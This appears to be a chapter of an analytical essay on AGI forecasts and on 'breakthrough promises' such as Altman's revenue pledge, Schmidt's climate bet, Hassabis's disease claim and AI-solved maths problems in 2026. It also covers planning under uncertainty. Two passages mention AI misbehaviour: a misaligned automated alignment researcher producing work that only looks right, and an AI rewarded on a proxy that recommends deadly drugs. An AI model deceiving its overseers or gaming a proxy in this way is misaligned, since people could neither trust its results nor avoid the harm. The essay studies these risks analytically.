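*Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023) treats running cost as one of ten conditions that would have to be met by 2043. The paper was an entry in a contest run by Open Philanthropy, whose judges put the chance of AGI by 2043 between about 10% and 45%. The contest defined AGI as AI that people can quickly and cheaply train to do nearly all valuable tasks at human cost or less. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders also required companies to have deployed it at scale, and called this transformative AGI. They gave each of the ten conditions a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones had been met.

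| Condition | Probability |
|---|---|
| Somebody invents the algorithms | 60% |
| AGI can learn faster than people do | 40% |
| Running it costs less than $25 an hour for the equivalent of one person | 16% |
| Somebody invents cheap, capable robots and makes them in large numbers | 60% |
| Companies massively expand the production of chips and power | 46% |
| Regulation does not derail it | 70% |
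| AI itself does not cause a delay | 90% |
| War does not derail it | 70% |
| Pandemics do not derail it | 90% |
| Severe depressions do not derail it | 95% |

Multiplying the ten gives 0.4%.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders gave their lowest probability, 16%, to the condition that AGI would be cheap enough to run. They estimated that the brain performs 10²⁰ to 10²¹ operations a second and that computers in 2023 were about 100,000 times less cost-efficient than brains. They expected hardware to improve by no more than about a hundredfold in 15 years, which would leave a thousandfold gap. They didn't go lower than 16% because AGI might need far less computation than the brain. They thought there was an 80% chance that its needs were within a factor of 10,000 of the brain's in either direction. Moravec's estimate for the brain was at least ten million times lower than theirs, so the 16% depends on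 a number that experts have never agreed on. But even if AGI were certain to be cheap enough to run, the combined probability of all the conditions would be only 2.5%.

Critics object that long chains of probabilities make almost anything look unlikely, which Yudkowsky calls the multiple-stage fallacy. In August 2015, for example, the forecaster Nate Silver gave Donald Trump about a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination. Silver had split the campaign into six stages and given Trump roughly even odds at each. Trump won the following year. One surprise doesn't refute the method, but Silver's calculation shows how six unremarkable guesses can produce an extreme forecast.

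Allyn-Feuer and Sanders raised the objection themselves, writing that a framework that multiplies ten probabilities is "almost fated to produce low odds". They said it could mislead if it left out other routes to the same goal, or if its author forgot to update each probability on the success of the earlier steps. They believed they had avoided both mistakes. They kept their steps general, so that most routes to AGI would have to pass through them, and they assumed that a world close to AGI would build chip factories much faster than today's world does, while facing higher risks of war and regulation.

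The paper's answer on alternative routes is fairly good for its own definition of AGI. A system that can do nearly all valuable work needs robots, because some of that work is physical. A definition that covers only intellectual work removes the need for robots and some of the requirements for chips and power. Quoting the 0.4% as the chance of this narrower kind of AGI is a misuse of the figure.

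Updating on earlier success is much harder to do well. Suppose every step is easier than Allyn-Feuer and Sanders thought, and we halve each chance of failure, so that a 60% chance of success becomes 80% and a 16% chance becomes 58%. No single change is outlandish, but the product rises from 0.4% to 12%. Someone who gives this optimistic version more than about a 5% chance of being right, and otherwise accepts the original numbers, should put the probability of transformative AGI by 2043 above 1%.

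Success or failure at one step is also evidence about the others. If researchers had invented the algorithms and taught machines to learn faster than people, we would have good reason to think the hopeful version was right, and should raise the probabilities of the later steps. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders tried to allow for this, but few people can reliably imagine nine successes in a row and then judge the tenth as if they had seen the first nine happen.

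The same trick can support the opposite conclusion. Someone who believes AGI is coming could list ten obstacles, claim that AGI will fail to arrive only if every one of them holds, and multiply the probabilities to become nearly certain that it will arrive. The list of conditions is still useful, because people who disagree about the overall probability can find out which steps they disagree about. They can also check the numbers for several of the steps over time, such as the price of an hour's work and the growth of chip production.

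## Claims that advanced AI will solve the remaining problems

In the spring of 2019, when OpenAI had no revenue, the journalist Connie Loizos asked Sam Altman at a public event how the company would make money. He said he had no idea. He had given investors a "soft promise" that once OpenAI had built a generally intelligent system, the company would "ask it to figure out a way to generate an investment return for you". Brian Merchant, who recounts the exchange in a report for the AI Now Institute, writes that the audience laughed and that Altman told them they could laugh, but he really believed it.

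This was a breakthrough promise, because Altman expected AI that did not exist yet to solve a problem nobody at OpenAI could solve. The revenue did come, after OpenAI began selling access to its language models in 2020 and released ChatGPT in 2022. By 2024, according to Merchant, it was projecting revenue at a rate of $3.4 billion a year, and investors valued it at $157 billion. By July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic together were taking in about $100 billion a year.

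But OpenAI earned its money by selling models, a plan people devised, and began doing so long before anyone claimed to have AGI. Its revenue is evidence that capable AI is valuable, and it counts against anyone who laughed because they thought the company would never have customers, but it isn't evidence that an AGI can invent a business for its owners. If Jensen Huang is right that AGI has arrived, OpenAI could now test that promise by asking an AGI to invent one.

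### Three conditions

A breakthrough promise comes true only if three things happen:

1. Sufficiently advanced AI arrives in time.
2. It can solve this particular problem.
3. People put the solution to use in time.

Let q be the probability of all three. Suppose that AI has a 50% chance of arriving in time, a 60% chance of solving the problem if it arrives, and that people have a 50% chance of using the solution in time if there is one. Then

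q = 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.15.

None of these numbers is pessimistic, but the promise has less than a one in six chance of coming true.

Suppose the problem will cost society $1,000 billion if nobody solves it. A programme that doesn't depend on future AI costs $100 billion and has a 70% chance of solving it. Waiting for AI costs nothing at first but leaves an 85% chance of losing $1,000 billion, so its expected cost is $850 billion. A government that funds the programme pays $100 billion and loses the $1,000 billion only if both the programme and AI fail. The chance of that is 0.3 × 0.85, or 25.5%, so the expected cost is $100 billion + $255 billion = $355 billion.

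If L is the loss, C the cost of the programme and p its chance of success, the expected costs are

- waiting: (1 − q)L
- acting: C + (1 − p)(1 − q)L

Waiting is cheaper only if

q > 1 − C/(pL).

In the example, q would have to exceed 1 − 100/700, or about 0.86. If the three conditions were equally likely, each would need a probability of about 95%.

Each probability has to be estimated on the assumption that the earlier conditions hold, as with Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's ten conditions. Someone who estimates the three separately and multiplies them is assuming that the conditions are independent, which they may not be. For example, AI might be more likely to solve problems easily if it arrives early. The table keeps the separate probabilities at 50%, 60% and 50% and changes only how the conditions are related.

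| Relation between the conditions | q | Cost of waiting | Cost of acting |
|---|---|---|---|
| They never all hold together | 0 | 1,000 | 400 |
| They are independent | 0.15 | 850 | 355 |
| They coincide as often as possible | 0.50 | 500 | 250 |

Acting is cheaper in every row. The most favourable relation raises q only to 0.5, because a promise can't be more likely to come true than its least likely condition.

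The calculation also assumes that AI is just as likely to succeed if the programme fails, but some problems may be too hard for both. If AI always failed when the programme did, acting would cost 400 regardless of q, and waiting would cost less once q passed 0.6. That threshold is lower than 0.86 but still four times the example's value of 0.15.

### When waiting is right

Acting is cheaper in this example mainly because the programme costs so little compared with the loss. Suppose it cost 650 instead of 100. With no help expected from AI, acting would cost 950 and waiting 1,000, so the programme would be just worth having. With q at 0.15, acting would cost 905 and waiting 850, so cancelling the programme would be the better choice even though the promised help from AI would probably not arrive.

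People have sometimes been right to wait for better technology. In 1999 Chris Gottbrath and colleagues at the University of Arizona worked out when a scientist should delay a long calculation, given that computers were doubling in speed every 18 months. If the calculation would take T months on today's computer, and she waits t months before buying a new one, she finishes after

t + T × 2^(−t/18) months.

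If computer speed doubles every 18 months, waiting to buy a computer helps only if the calculation would take more than 18/ln 2, or about 26, months on one bought today. For a calculation that would take five years, the best plan is to wait 22 months and then buy a computer, which brings the total time, including the wait, to 48 months instead of 60.

The scientist could rely on a steady trend, she knew that the new computer would run her program, and nobody suffered while she waited. People waiting for AI to solve a social problem usually have none of these advantages. If the loss of 1,000 builds up evenly over twenty years and AI solves the problem after ten, half the loss has already happened, and the expected loss from waiting in the original example rises from 850 to 925. Governments can also spend part of the money now and decide about the rest later, an option discussed in the next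 section.

### Schmidt's bet on the climate

In 2024, an interviewer asked Eric Schmidt whether it was possible to meet both AI's energy demand and climate goals. According to ITPro, Schmidt answered that we would miss the goals anyway "because we're not organized to do it". He added, "I'd rather bet on AI solving the problem than constraining it". A month earlier, Altman had listed "fixing the climate" among the triumphs that near-limitless intelligence could bring (Elsayed-Ali, 2025).

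In that sentence, Schmidt was rejecting constraints on AI, not telling people to stop trying to cut emissions and wait for AI, though critics often read it that way. He also doubted that saving energy would be enough. Business Insider quotes him telling the audience that "we're not going to get there through conservation", because AI's energy needs would far exceed any savings.

The emissions of the companies building AI have risen sharply. Elsayed-Ali cites company-reported increases of 48% at Google from 2019 to 2023 and 29% at Microsoft from 2020 to 2023. Microsoft's increase came largely from building data centres, including the steel, concrete and chips that go into them.

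These are large increases for two companies that had promised to cut their emissions, but they are small on a world scale. In its 2025 report *Energy and AI*, the International Energy Agency estimated that electricity use by all data centres, not only those for AI, caused about 180 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, or about half a percent of the world's emissions from burning fuel. The agency expected this to reach 300 million tonnes by 2035, or 500 million if AI grew very fast. It also estimated that wide use of existing AI applications, for example to run factories and power grids more efficiently, could cut energy-related emissions in 2035 by about 5%. That would be several times what the data centres emit, but far too little to stop climate change.

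The figures support Schmidt on one point, that constraining AI at its present size would do little for the climate and might prevent larger savings elsewhere. But the savings in the agency's estimate depend on companies and governments adopting applications that already exist, not on a breakthrough. The agency saw no sign of adoption on the necessary scale.

Schmidt's reason for giving up on the climate goals also counts against his bet. If countries are too poorly organised to build enough of the clean power they already know how to build, they may be too poorly organised to use whatever AI invents. He could answer that AI might find something so cheap that companies would adopt it without countries having to organise. This is plausible, since solar panels spread quickly once they became cheap. But the second condition then becomes harder to meet, because the AI must find a solution that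 is cheap as well as effective.

Someone might still prefer to fund AI instead of a conventional programme. In the original example, a government that spent its 100 on AI would have to raise q from 0.15 to about 0.75 to match the programme. Schmidt did not estimate how much difference the bet would make.

### Curing all disease

Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, told *60 Minutes* in April 2025 that AI might help cure all disease, perhaps "within the next decade or so". He has a better record than most people who make such claims. He shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins. Laboratories had often spent months or years working out the shape of a single protein, and AlphaFold has now predicted the shapes of more than 200 million.

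A protein's shape can help a chemist design a drug, but most drugs fail later, when doctors test them on people. An industry study of drugs in development between 2011 and 2020 found that 7.9% of those entering human trials won approval in the United States. Those drugs took an average of 10.5 years to get from the first trial to approval. At that pace, a drug that entered trials on the day Hassabis spoke would reach patients in late 2035. AI that arrives in 2030 could meet his date only if trials became much faster.

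Trials can be much faster. Researchers published the genome of the Covid virus in January 2020, and regulators authorised the first thoroughly tested vaccines that December. Governments had paid for factories before they knew whether the vaccines worked, and the virus was spreading so widely that researchers had trial results within months. A trial of a drug to prevent Alzheimer's disease is much harder to speed up, because researchers have to wait to see who becomes ill. AI could raise the success rate by choosing better drugs to test, but people would still have to take the drugs and researchers would still have to wait for the results.

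Getting a cure to patients can take even longer. Doctors have been able to cure most cases of tuberculosis with antibiotics since the 1950s, yet the disease still kills more than a million people a year. Many of them live where clinics are scarce or patients can't complete months of treatment. An AI that discovered a better antibiotic would help, especially against resistant strains, but places with few clinics would still need more of them.

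The word "all" also makes the promise very strict, since there are thousands of diseases and new ones appear. Even if AI cured nine tenths of them by 2035, Hassabis would have been wrong. Amodei's prediction to the UN Security Council in September 2026 was much vaguer. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model*, he predicted "profound progress in the near future" on ancient diseases, which almost any medical advance could satisfy. A forecast that deaths from a named cancer will halve by a given year would be less exciting than either claim, but people could check it.

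### Using AI to align AI

AI companies have made a similar promise about the dangers of their own work. Alignment is the problem of making AI systems reliably do what people intend, and nobody knows how to solve it for systems much more capable than people. In July 2023, OpenAI announced a team called Superalignment, which aimed to solve the main technical problems within four years. The team planned to build an automated researcher of roughly human ability, then run many copies of it to do the rest of the work. OpenAI promised the team a fifth of the computing power it had secured at the time of the announcement.

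The best argument for the plan is that checking an idea is often easier than coming up with it. If that holds for alignment, people could supervise automated researchers more capable than themselves. The team first tested whether a weak supervisor can train a stronger system. In an experiment published in December 2023, a model about as capable as GPT-2 labeled examples, and the team trained GPT-4 on those labels, including the mistakes. On language tasks, GPT-4 did much better than its supervisor, and with the best method it came close to the level of GPT-3.5. The same approach worked less well for training a model to judge which chatbot answers people would prefer.

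OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024, less than a year into its four-year plan, after both of the team's leaders had left. One of them, Jan Leike, wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power and that OpenAI had put products ahead of safety. The plan failed because the company did not keep supporting it, so its failure is not evidence about whether AI can solve alignment. But a company that neglects its alignment researchers might also neglect the discoveries of automated researchers.

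Leike moved to Anthropic, which in August 2026 was pursuing the same idea with automated researchers. Such researchers are likely to do best on problems with a clear score. In the 2023 experiment, for example, the team had the right answers and could count how many GPT-4 got right. The hard case is a system whose work nobody can check, and a misaligned automated researcher might produce work that only looked right. Good results on problems with known answers are encouraging, but they don't show that people could rely on the same researchers when the answers are unknown.

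The wait-or-act calculation also changes here, because advanced AI causes the problem it is supposed to solve. If it never arrives, there is nothing to align, so the first condition drops out. With the other two probabilities from the example, the plan would have a 30% chance of working (0.6 × 0.5) if advanced AI does arrive. The date of arrival matters less than whether AI becomes good enough to do alignment research before it becomes too dangerous to trust with the job.

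### The mathematics of 2026

The strongest evidence that AI can solve problems people have failed to solve comes from mathematics. In 2000, the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for a solution to each of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, and mathematicians solved only one in the next 25 years. In the autumn of 2026, AI companies and their employees announced results on two more.

| Announced in 2026 | Result | State of checking |
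|---|---|---|
| 8 September, by OpenAI | The Navier–Stokes equations for the flow of fluids can break down | Software accepted the proof, and mathematicians generally believe it |
| October, by OpenAI | More than 700 results at once | Many have proofs that software can check, and OpenAI warned that the others could contain errors |
| 20 November, by Levent Alpöge of Anthropic | The Riemann hypothesis, about the distribution of prime numbers | Independent checkers accepted the proof |
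| 20 November, by Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University | A stronger result on Navier–Stokes | In the days after the announcement, nobody outside the team had reported checking it |

The checking relies on Lean, a programming language for writing proofs so that software can test every step. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced a written proof and a Lean version. According to NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026), about 10,000 AI agents worked on the problem for 88 hours. At OpenAI's public prices, the computing would have cost $6 million to $10 million.

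Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which he found with Claude, runs to 17 million lines of Lean. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) explains how volunteers checked it within about a day. Dozens of people compiled the code. Two tools confirmed that it proves the standard statement of the hypothesis, which experts had vetted earlier, and not a similar but easier one. Several independent programs then checked the proof itself. The volunteers had already published their check of the statement when Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* reported that nobody outside the team had yet confirmed it.

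The Clay Institute has been slower. Its rules require a solution to appear in a suitable publication and then win general acceptance over at least two years, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026). In early December, International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reported that the institute had not decided whether to award Alpöge the prize. Its president said the rules dated from "a pre-AI era". The delay mostly concerns credit and procedure and isn't a good reason to doubt the proof.

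After these results, sceptics who had put a low probability on AI solving such problems should revise their estimates, which were too cautious, at least about mathematics. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* reports that superforecasters had given only a 10% chance that anyone would solve another Millennium problem by the end of the year. The mathematician Terence Tao had recently suggested 2050 for an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

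It is less clear how much sooner the proofs came because of AI. Mathematicians expected Navier–Stokes to be the next Millennium problem solved, and Buckmaster and Alpöge were already close, with the help of AI tools. OpenAI began its own attempt after hearing rumours that two Millennium problems had been solved, which was a useful hint that they could be. Buckmaster believes that OpenAI also knew something about his method, and the company denies using his and Alpöge's prompts or proofs. Understanding AI describes a rival 900-page proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Alessandro Maria Masullo wrote without AI. Mathematicians are still checking it, but if it is correct, people would have had a proof at about the same time without Claude.

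Many mathematicians also hoped that a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which almost everyone already believed, would explain why it is true and supply ideas for other problems. The proofs have not yet done this. Alpöge admitted that he was not an expert in the parts Claude had worked out, and James Maynard of Oxford told NPR that it had been very difficult to extract any human understanding from OpenAI's proof. Buckmaster expects a deeper understanding of Navier–Stokes to lead to better models of turbulence and of the lift on aircraft. AI has solved the problem as promised, but engineers can't get those models from the proof until people understand it.

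### The enzyme dispute

Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (23 September 2026) describes how about 950 Claude agents searched a DNA database for 21 hours, looking for unusual examples of an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA. One agent noticed a repeating pattern of DNA beside the gene for such an enzyme in viruses that infect bacteria. This arrangement resembled CRISPR, a bacterial defence system that scientists turned into a gene-editing tool.

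Nobody yet knows what the system does. Aaron Engelhart, a University of Minnesota biologist who was not involved, told Scripps News that the results were very interesting but did not demonstrate gene editing (*Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*). Anthropic had published them without peer review. Amodei called the finding preliminary when he spoke to the Security Council, but he still used it to support his prediction about disease.

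Days after the announcement, Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who had just finished his doctorate at the University of Copenhagen, said that his unpublished research described "essentially the same finding". He had used Claude extensively in that research. According to The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), he said his team had been sharing its work with Claude, and he doubted that the model had made the discovery independently.

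Anthropic maintains that it did. The company's preprint, *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays* (Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues), cites transcripts in which Claude examines the DNA directly and recognises the odd repeats. It also traces this behaviour to signals inside the model that respond to repeated DNA. This is good evidence about how Claude behaved during the search, but it can't completely rule out that something the model had learned earlier made it more likely to notice the pattern. Outsiders can't inspect the training data to find out.

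If Claude found the pattern independently, it did in 21 hours what had taken a specialist years of research, which is impressive even though he got there first. If it had learned from his work, the episode is much weaker evidence that it can make discoveries. Either way, a person had already solved the problem, and the finding has not cured anyone.

### Where answers are cheap to check

Mathematics is an unusually favourable field for AI because wrong proposals can cost very little to check. Suppose one in a thousand of an AI system's proposals is correct. If software can check each proposal for a dollar, finding a correct one costs about $1,000. If each check is a clinical trial that costs $20 million, finding a correct one costs about $20 billion, and the trials will harm some of the people who take part. A better system might get one proposal in ten right, which would cut the cost of the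 trials to $200 million. AI therefore needs better judgement about what to test in medicine than in mathematics, where it can succeed despite many bad guesses.

Easy checking also helps during training. A company can let a model attempt millions of mathematical problems, score every answer automatically and reward the correct ones. It can't do that with treatments whose effects take ten years to appear. This may be one reason models have improved so quickly at mathematics and programming. Understanding AI raises the possibility that models will solve the hardest mathematical problems while still struggling to plan a wedding.

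Even with Lean, people still have to check that the formal statement is the one they meant to prove, because Lean confirms only that the code proves it. Mathematicians already had an exact statement of the Riemann hypothesis, but doctors often have to use a substitute for what they really want to know. In the 1980s, many doctors gave heart-attack patients drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, because such heartbeats were a warning of sudden death. The drugs did suppress them, but in a trial reported in 1989, patients on two of the drugs were more than twice as likely to die as those on a placebo. An AI system rewarded for suppressing irregular heartbeats would have recommended the same drugs.

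A mathematical problem also doesn't need a factory, regulator or patient before it counts as solved, so the third condition in a breakthrough promise is nearly always met in mathematics. For disease and climate, that condition may be the hardest to meet. Even if the results of 2026 persuaded someone to raise the chance that AI can solve a problem from 60% to 95%, q in the original example would rise only from 0.15 to 0.24.

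Some problems in medicine and climate are much closer to mathematics than others because proposed solutions are easier to test. AlphaFold's designers could test its predictions against protein shapes that laboratories had measured but not yet published, and a chemist can test a new battery material in weeks. At the other extreme, some scientists have proposed cooling the planet by spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere. AI might improve the design, but nobody can test the full effect without doing it to the whole planet.

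## Committing money and policy before the evidence arrives

Companies and governments have to act on forecasts of AGI before they know whether the forecasts are right. A company that orders a data centre has to choose its size a year or two before it opens, without knowing how much customers will use it. The company needs to estimate the probability that AGI will arrive by then, but as in the wait-or-act calculation, it also has to compare what it would lose by building too much with what it would lose by building too little. People insure their houses against fires that will probably never happen, because a fire would cost them far more than the premium.

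An executive's spending can be a poor guide to his forecast. Dario Amodei expects AGI very soon but argues for restraint, while Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, argues for building fast without committing to a date.

### Amodei's trillion dollars

In February 2026 Amodei told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that AI could amount to "a country of geniuses in the data center" within one to two years, according to *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains his spending caution* (Ma, 2026). He meant AI systems working at the level of Nobel Prize winners. Patel asked why, in that case, Anthropic wasn't buying far more compute.

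Amodei answered with arithmetic in Patel's transcript, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. Anthropic's revenue had grown about tenfold a year, to roughly $10 billion by the end of 2025. At that pace, it would reach $100 billion at the end of 2026 and $1 trillion at the end of 2027. Data centres take a year or two to build or reserve, so Anthropic already had to decide how much compute it would want by then. If it committed to $1 trillion of compute a year and revenue came to only $800 billion, he said, no hedge could save it from bankruptcy.

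He added that the company would also fail if growth slowed to fivefold or if his forecast was off by a year. At fivefold growth, revenue would rise from $10 billion to $50 billion and then to $250 billion, $750 billion less than the compute bill. If revenue reached $1 trillion a year late, it would be $100 billion at the end of 2027, and the gap would be $900 billion.

The $800 billion example is the weakest of these, because it assumes that Anthropic would spend all its expected revenue on compute. Elsewhere in the interview, Amodei described a simplified AI company that pays $100 billion a year for compute and earns $150 billion. At that ratio, a forecast of $1 trillion in revenue would justify about $667 billion of compute, which $800 billion in revenue would cover. Revenue of $250 billion would still fall far short, so his main point holds.

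A company could also predict the arrival of AGI correctly and still go bankrupt if revenue came later than it expected. Amodei thought that trillions in revenue might follow the "country of geniuses" by one or two years, or conceivably five, partly because new drugs take so long to reach patients. He therefore planned for hundreds of billions of dollars of compute instead of trillions, and accepted that Anthropic might be unable to serve all its customers.

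### How Anthropic's revenue turned out

Amodei's $10 billion was a run rate, which companies usually calculate by multiplying a recent month's revenue by twelve. Booked revenue is what a company has earned over a period, and a fast-growing company's booked revenue is much lower than its latest run rate. If a run rate grows at a constant percentage rate from $10 billion to $100 billion over a year, the company books only about $39 billion in that year.

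The table compares Amodei's two growth rates with the run rates journalists have reported. The February figure comes from The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei suggests OpenAI doesn't "really understand the risks they're taking"*. The July figure comes from Reuters, which cited one unnamed source.

| Run rate | At tenfold growth | At fivefold growth | Reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of 2026 | $10 billion | $10 billion | about $10 billion |
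| Mid-February 2026 | $13 billion | $12 billion | $14 billion |
| End of July 2026 | $38 billion | $26 billion | more than $65 billion |
| End of 2026 | $100 billion | $50 billion | |
| End of 2027 | $1,000 billion | $250 billion | |

Anthropic grew faster than even the tenfold path. But if its run rate grew by a constant percentage each month from $10 billion to $65 billion, it booked only about $17 billion in revenue over those seven months, and it has to pay for compute out of the money it receives.

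With hindsight, Amodei could probably have used more compute than he ordered, but his caution wasn't a mistake, because in February he could not have known which path the company would follow. Even from July's higher base, fivefold growth would bring the run rate to only about $640 billion by the end of 2027, so a commitment to $1 trillion a year would still be dangerous.

### Zuckerberg's couple of hundred billion

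In September 2025 Zuckerberg said it would be "very unfortunate" if Meta misspent a couple of hundred billion dollars, but that "the risk is higher on the other side". His reason, reported in *Mark Zuckerberg says Meta 'misspending a couple of hundred billion'* (Smith, 2025), was that if superintelligence is possible in three years and Meta has planned its building around five, it will be poorly placed for what he expects to be the most important technology in history. He didn't estimate what that would cost, so his claim that this is the larger risk is only an assertion.

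Meta had just pledged to invest at least $600 billion in the United States through 2028. Part of this was a bet on superintelligence, but Meta's chief financial officer explained that the total also included its other American business operations.

Zuckerberg called a collapse of the AI boom "definitely a possibility" and compared the building of data centres with the railway and dot-com bubbles, as Lazarus (2025) reports in *It's not just Sam Altman warning about an AI bubble*. But he said Meta's survival didn't depend on AI, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic had to keep raising money. In Meta's earnings call (2025) the next month, he told investors that if superintelligence came late, the company would use the extra compute in its core business and, in the worst case, slow its building for a while.

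These differences can justify opposite choices. Suppose several companies agree on the chance that demand for AI will arrive on time. A large data centre will earn $300 billion if it does and lose $200 billion if it doesn't. A small one will earn $100 billion or lose $20 billion. Compared with the small one, the large one earns $200 billion more if demand is on time and loses $180 billion more if it is late.

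If G is the extra gain and H the extra loss, the large data centre is the better choice when the chance of demand arriving on time is greater than

H / (G + H).

Now suppose one company can recover $100 billion of the loss by using idle computers to improve its advertising. Another is a start-up that would go bankrupt and lose future business worth $400 billion.

| Company | Extra gain if on time | Extra loss if late | Build large if the chance exceeds |
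|---|---|---|---|
| No other use for the computers, but can absorb the loss | $200 billion | $180 billion | 47% |
| Can use the computers for advertising | $200 billion | $80 billion | 29% |
| Would go bankrupt | $200 billion | $580 billion | 74% |

If all of them put the chance at 50%, the advertising company should build large and the start-up should build small. Some of the start-up's shareholders might still prefer to build large, because they can lose only what they have invested. Its lenders and suppliers would bear the rest of the loss.

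Sarma and colleagues rate capital investment as one of the most robust signals of what the industry believes about near-term progress. The example is a reason to treat that signal more carefully, because the advertising company would build large at 30% and the start-up would build small at 70%. Patel suggested in the interview that Amodei's restraint in spending fitted a view that AI was ten years from creating trillions of dollars of value. Amodei denied this, and his fear of bankruptcy is enough to explain the restraint.

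### Building in stages

The thresholds in that table are useful only to someone who can estimate a probability. Under deep uncertainty, people can't agree on the probabilities, or even on a model for working them out. Planners have developed several methods that rely less on such agreement.

One is to commit money in stages. Economists call the right to continue or stop later a real option, by analogy with a financial option, which gives its owner the right to buy a share later without an obligation to do so. The planner works as follows:

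1. Divide the project into stages that can each be the last.
2. List what she expects to learn before each stage.
3. Start from the final stage and work out the best choice for each piece of news.
4. Pay for the opening stage if it is worth its price, counting the right to stop.

Suppose a data centre costs $100 million to build at once. It will be worth $180 million if demand is high and $40 million if it is low, and each is equally likely. Building it now brings an expected profit of $10 million. The company could instead pay $10 million for land and a power connection, wait a year to learn about demand, and then pay $95 million to finish the building only if demand is high. Its expected profit would be

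0.5 × (180 − 95) − 10 = $32.5 million.

The staged plan is better even though the finished building costs $5 million more. With these figures, it beats building everything at once and doing nothing, not only at a 50% chance of high demand but at any chance between about 12% and 91%. People who disagree widely about the probability could still agree on the plan.

Staging works only if the company learns something useful between stages and can actually stop. It fails when the market moves faster than the company can build. If rivals win customers during the year of waiting, and the data centre is worth less than $135 million even when demand is high, building at once is better. Zuckerberg worries about this. Anthropic had a similar problem, since at tenfold growth its revenue would multiply between ten and a hundred times while it waited for a new data centre to open.

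### Testing a plan against many futures

Robust decision making, which Robert Lempert and colleagues developed at RAND, starts with plans instead of forecasts. The analyst lists possible plans and uses a computer to calculate how each would turn out in thousands of widely varying futures, without saying how likely any future is. She then looks for a plan that does tolerably well in nearly all of them, finds the futures in which it fails, and changes the plan to cope with those.

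The next table shows a much smaller case, with invented figures. Each figure is the total cost to a country, in billions of dollars, of preparing for AGI and of any harm AGI then causes.

| Plan | AGI in 2028 | AGI in 2032 | AGI in 2045 | No AGI this century |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 500 | 500 | 200 | 0 |
| Train experts to test AI and write emergency plans | 480 | 150 | 60 | 20 |
| Crash programme | 200 | 100 | 120 | 100 |

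People often compare plans by regret, which is a plan's cost minus the cost of the best plan for the same future. If we leave out 2028 for now, the training plan's largest regret is 50, which occurs if AGI comes in 2032. The largest regret is 100 for the crash programme and 400 for doing nothing, so the training plan looks the most robust.

But if AGI comes in 2028, the experts won't have finished their training. The plan's largest regret rises to 280, and the crash programme, whose largest regret is still 100, becomes the safest choice. An analyst might respond by adding a small emergency team that could start work at once.

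The method therefore needs a believable estimate of how each plan would perform and a list of possible futures that includes the important ones. Because the method leaves out probabilities, people can also win an argument by adding a frightening future to the list. Sarma and colleagues warn that someone can defend almost any safety spending by pointing to a possible catastrophe. They add that badly designed rules also have costs, such as compliance work that large companies can afford and start-ups can't.

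Their own recommendations resemble the training plan. They want governments to employ more technical experts, test AI systems, track trends and build forums for international coordination. These steps would all be useful whether transformative AI arrives in 2030 or 2050. They acknowledge that many of these preparations might not be ready in time if AI company leaders are right that human-level AI will arrive between 2026 and 2029.

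### Triggers

A planner can also decide today what she will do if something happens later. She chooses an indicator, sets a trigger level, and writes down who will do what when the indicator reaches it. The level must leave enough time to act. Conditional trees, which earlier helped forecasters choose informative milestones, can also help her choose the indicator.

Suppose a government wants new safeguards ready before AI can complete tasks that take a person 2,000 hours, about a year's work. It needs four months to measure AI's abilities and agree on the result, and another twelve to put the safeguards in place. If the time horizon doubles at a constant rate, the trigger should be

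2,000 / 2^(L/d) hours,

where L is the 16 months the government needs, or about 487 days, and d is the doubling time in days. With METR's longer doubling time of 196 days, the trigger is about 360 hours. With its shorter one of 89 days, it is about 45 hours. A government that relied on the slower trend and then met the faster one would start far too late.

It also might not notice that AI had reached either level, because both are well above the 16-hour limit of METR's measurements. A trigger needs an indicator that people can still measure when it matters, and someone with the authority and willingness to act.

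### The evidence dilemma

Governments have to choose between acting early on weak evidence and waiting for better evidence that may come too late. The International AI Safety Report, published in January 2025 and written by about a hundred experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, called this the evidence dilemma. Early measures may be useless or unnecessary. But if AI's abilities jump suddenly, a government that waited may no longer be able to prevent the harm.

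Anthropic has run into the same problem in assessing the risk of biological weapons. In its announcement of a new safety policy, Anthropic (2026) says that its models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge. It can therefore no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but the tests don't prove that the risk is high either. The company supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were ambiguous, partly because more powerful models were available by the time the trial finished.

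Sarma and colleagues propose that governments set triggers for reassessing their plans. Their suggested triggers include the weeks-long software projects mentioned earlier and the point at which AI substantially automates more than half of AI research. AI companies have the best data on how much of their research is automated, so a government would have to persuade or compel them to share it.

Different policies may require different evidence. Security rules should depend on what AI can do in tests, since a model that can help design a pathogen is dangerous before anyone sells it. Support for research should continue whatever people believe about timelines. Governments can wait for visible effects on jobs and wages before helping workers, but only if they have already built the systems to deliver that help, which takes years.

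Yet the same review warns against treating indicators as "trip wires" that trigger an automatic response. AI has already passed professional examinations and many tests that people expected to remain hard for years, and no single result changed policy dramatically. People struggle to specify the right threshold in advance, and they disagree about what it means when AI reaches it. Sarma and colleagues have good reasons to prefer reassessment to automatic action. But setting a date for reassessment doesn't make that disagreement easier to settle, and a government can reassess its plans and then do nothing.

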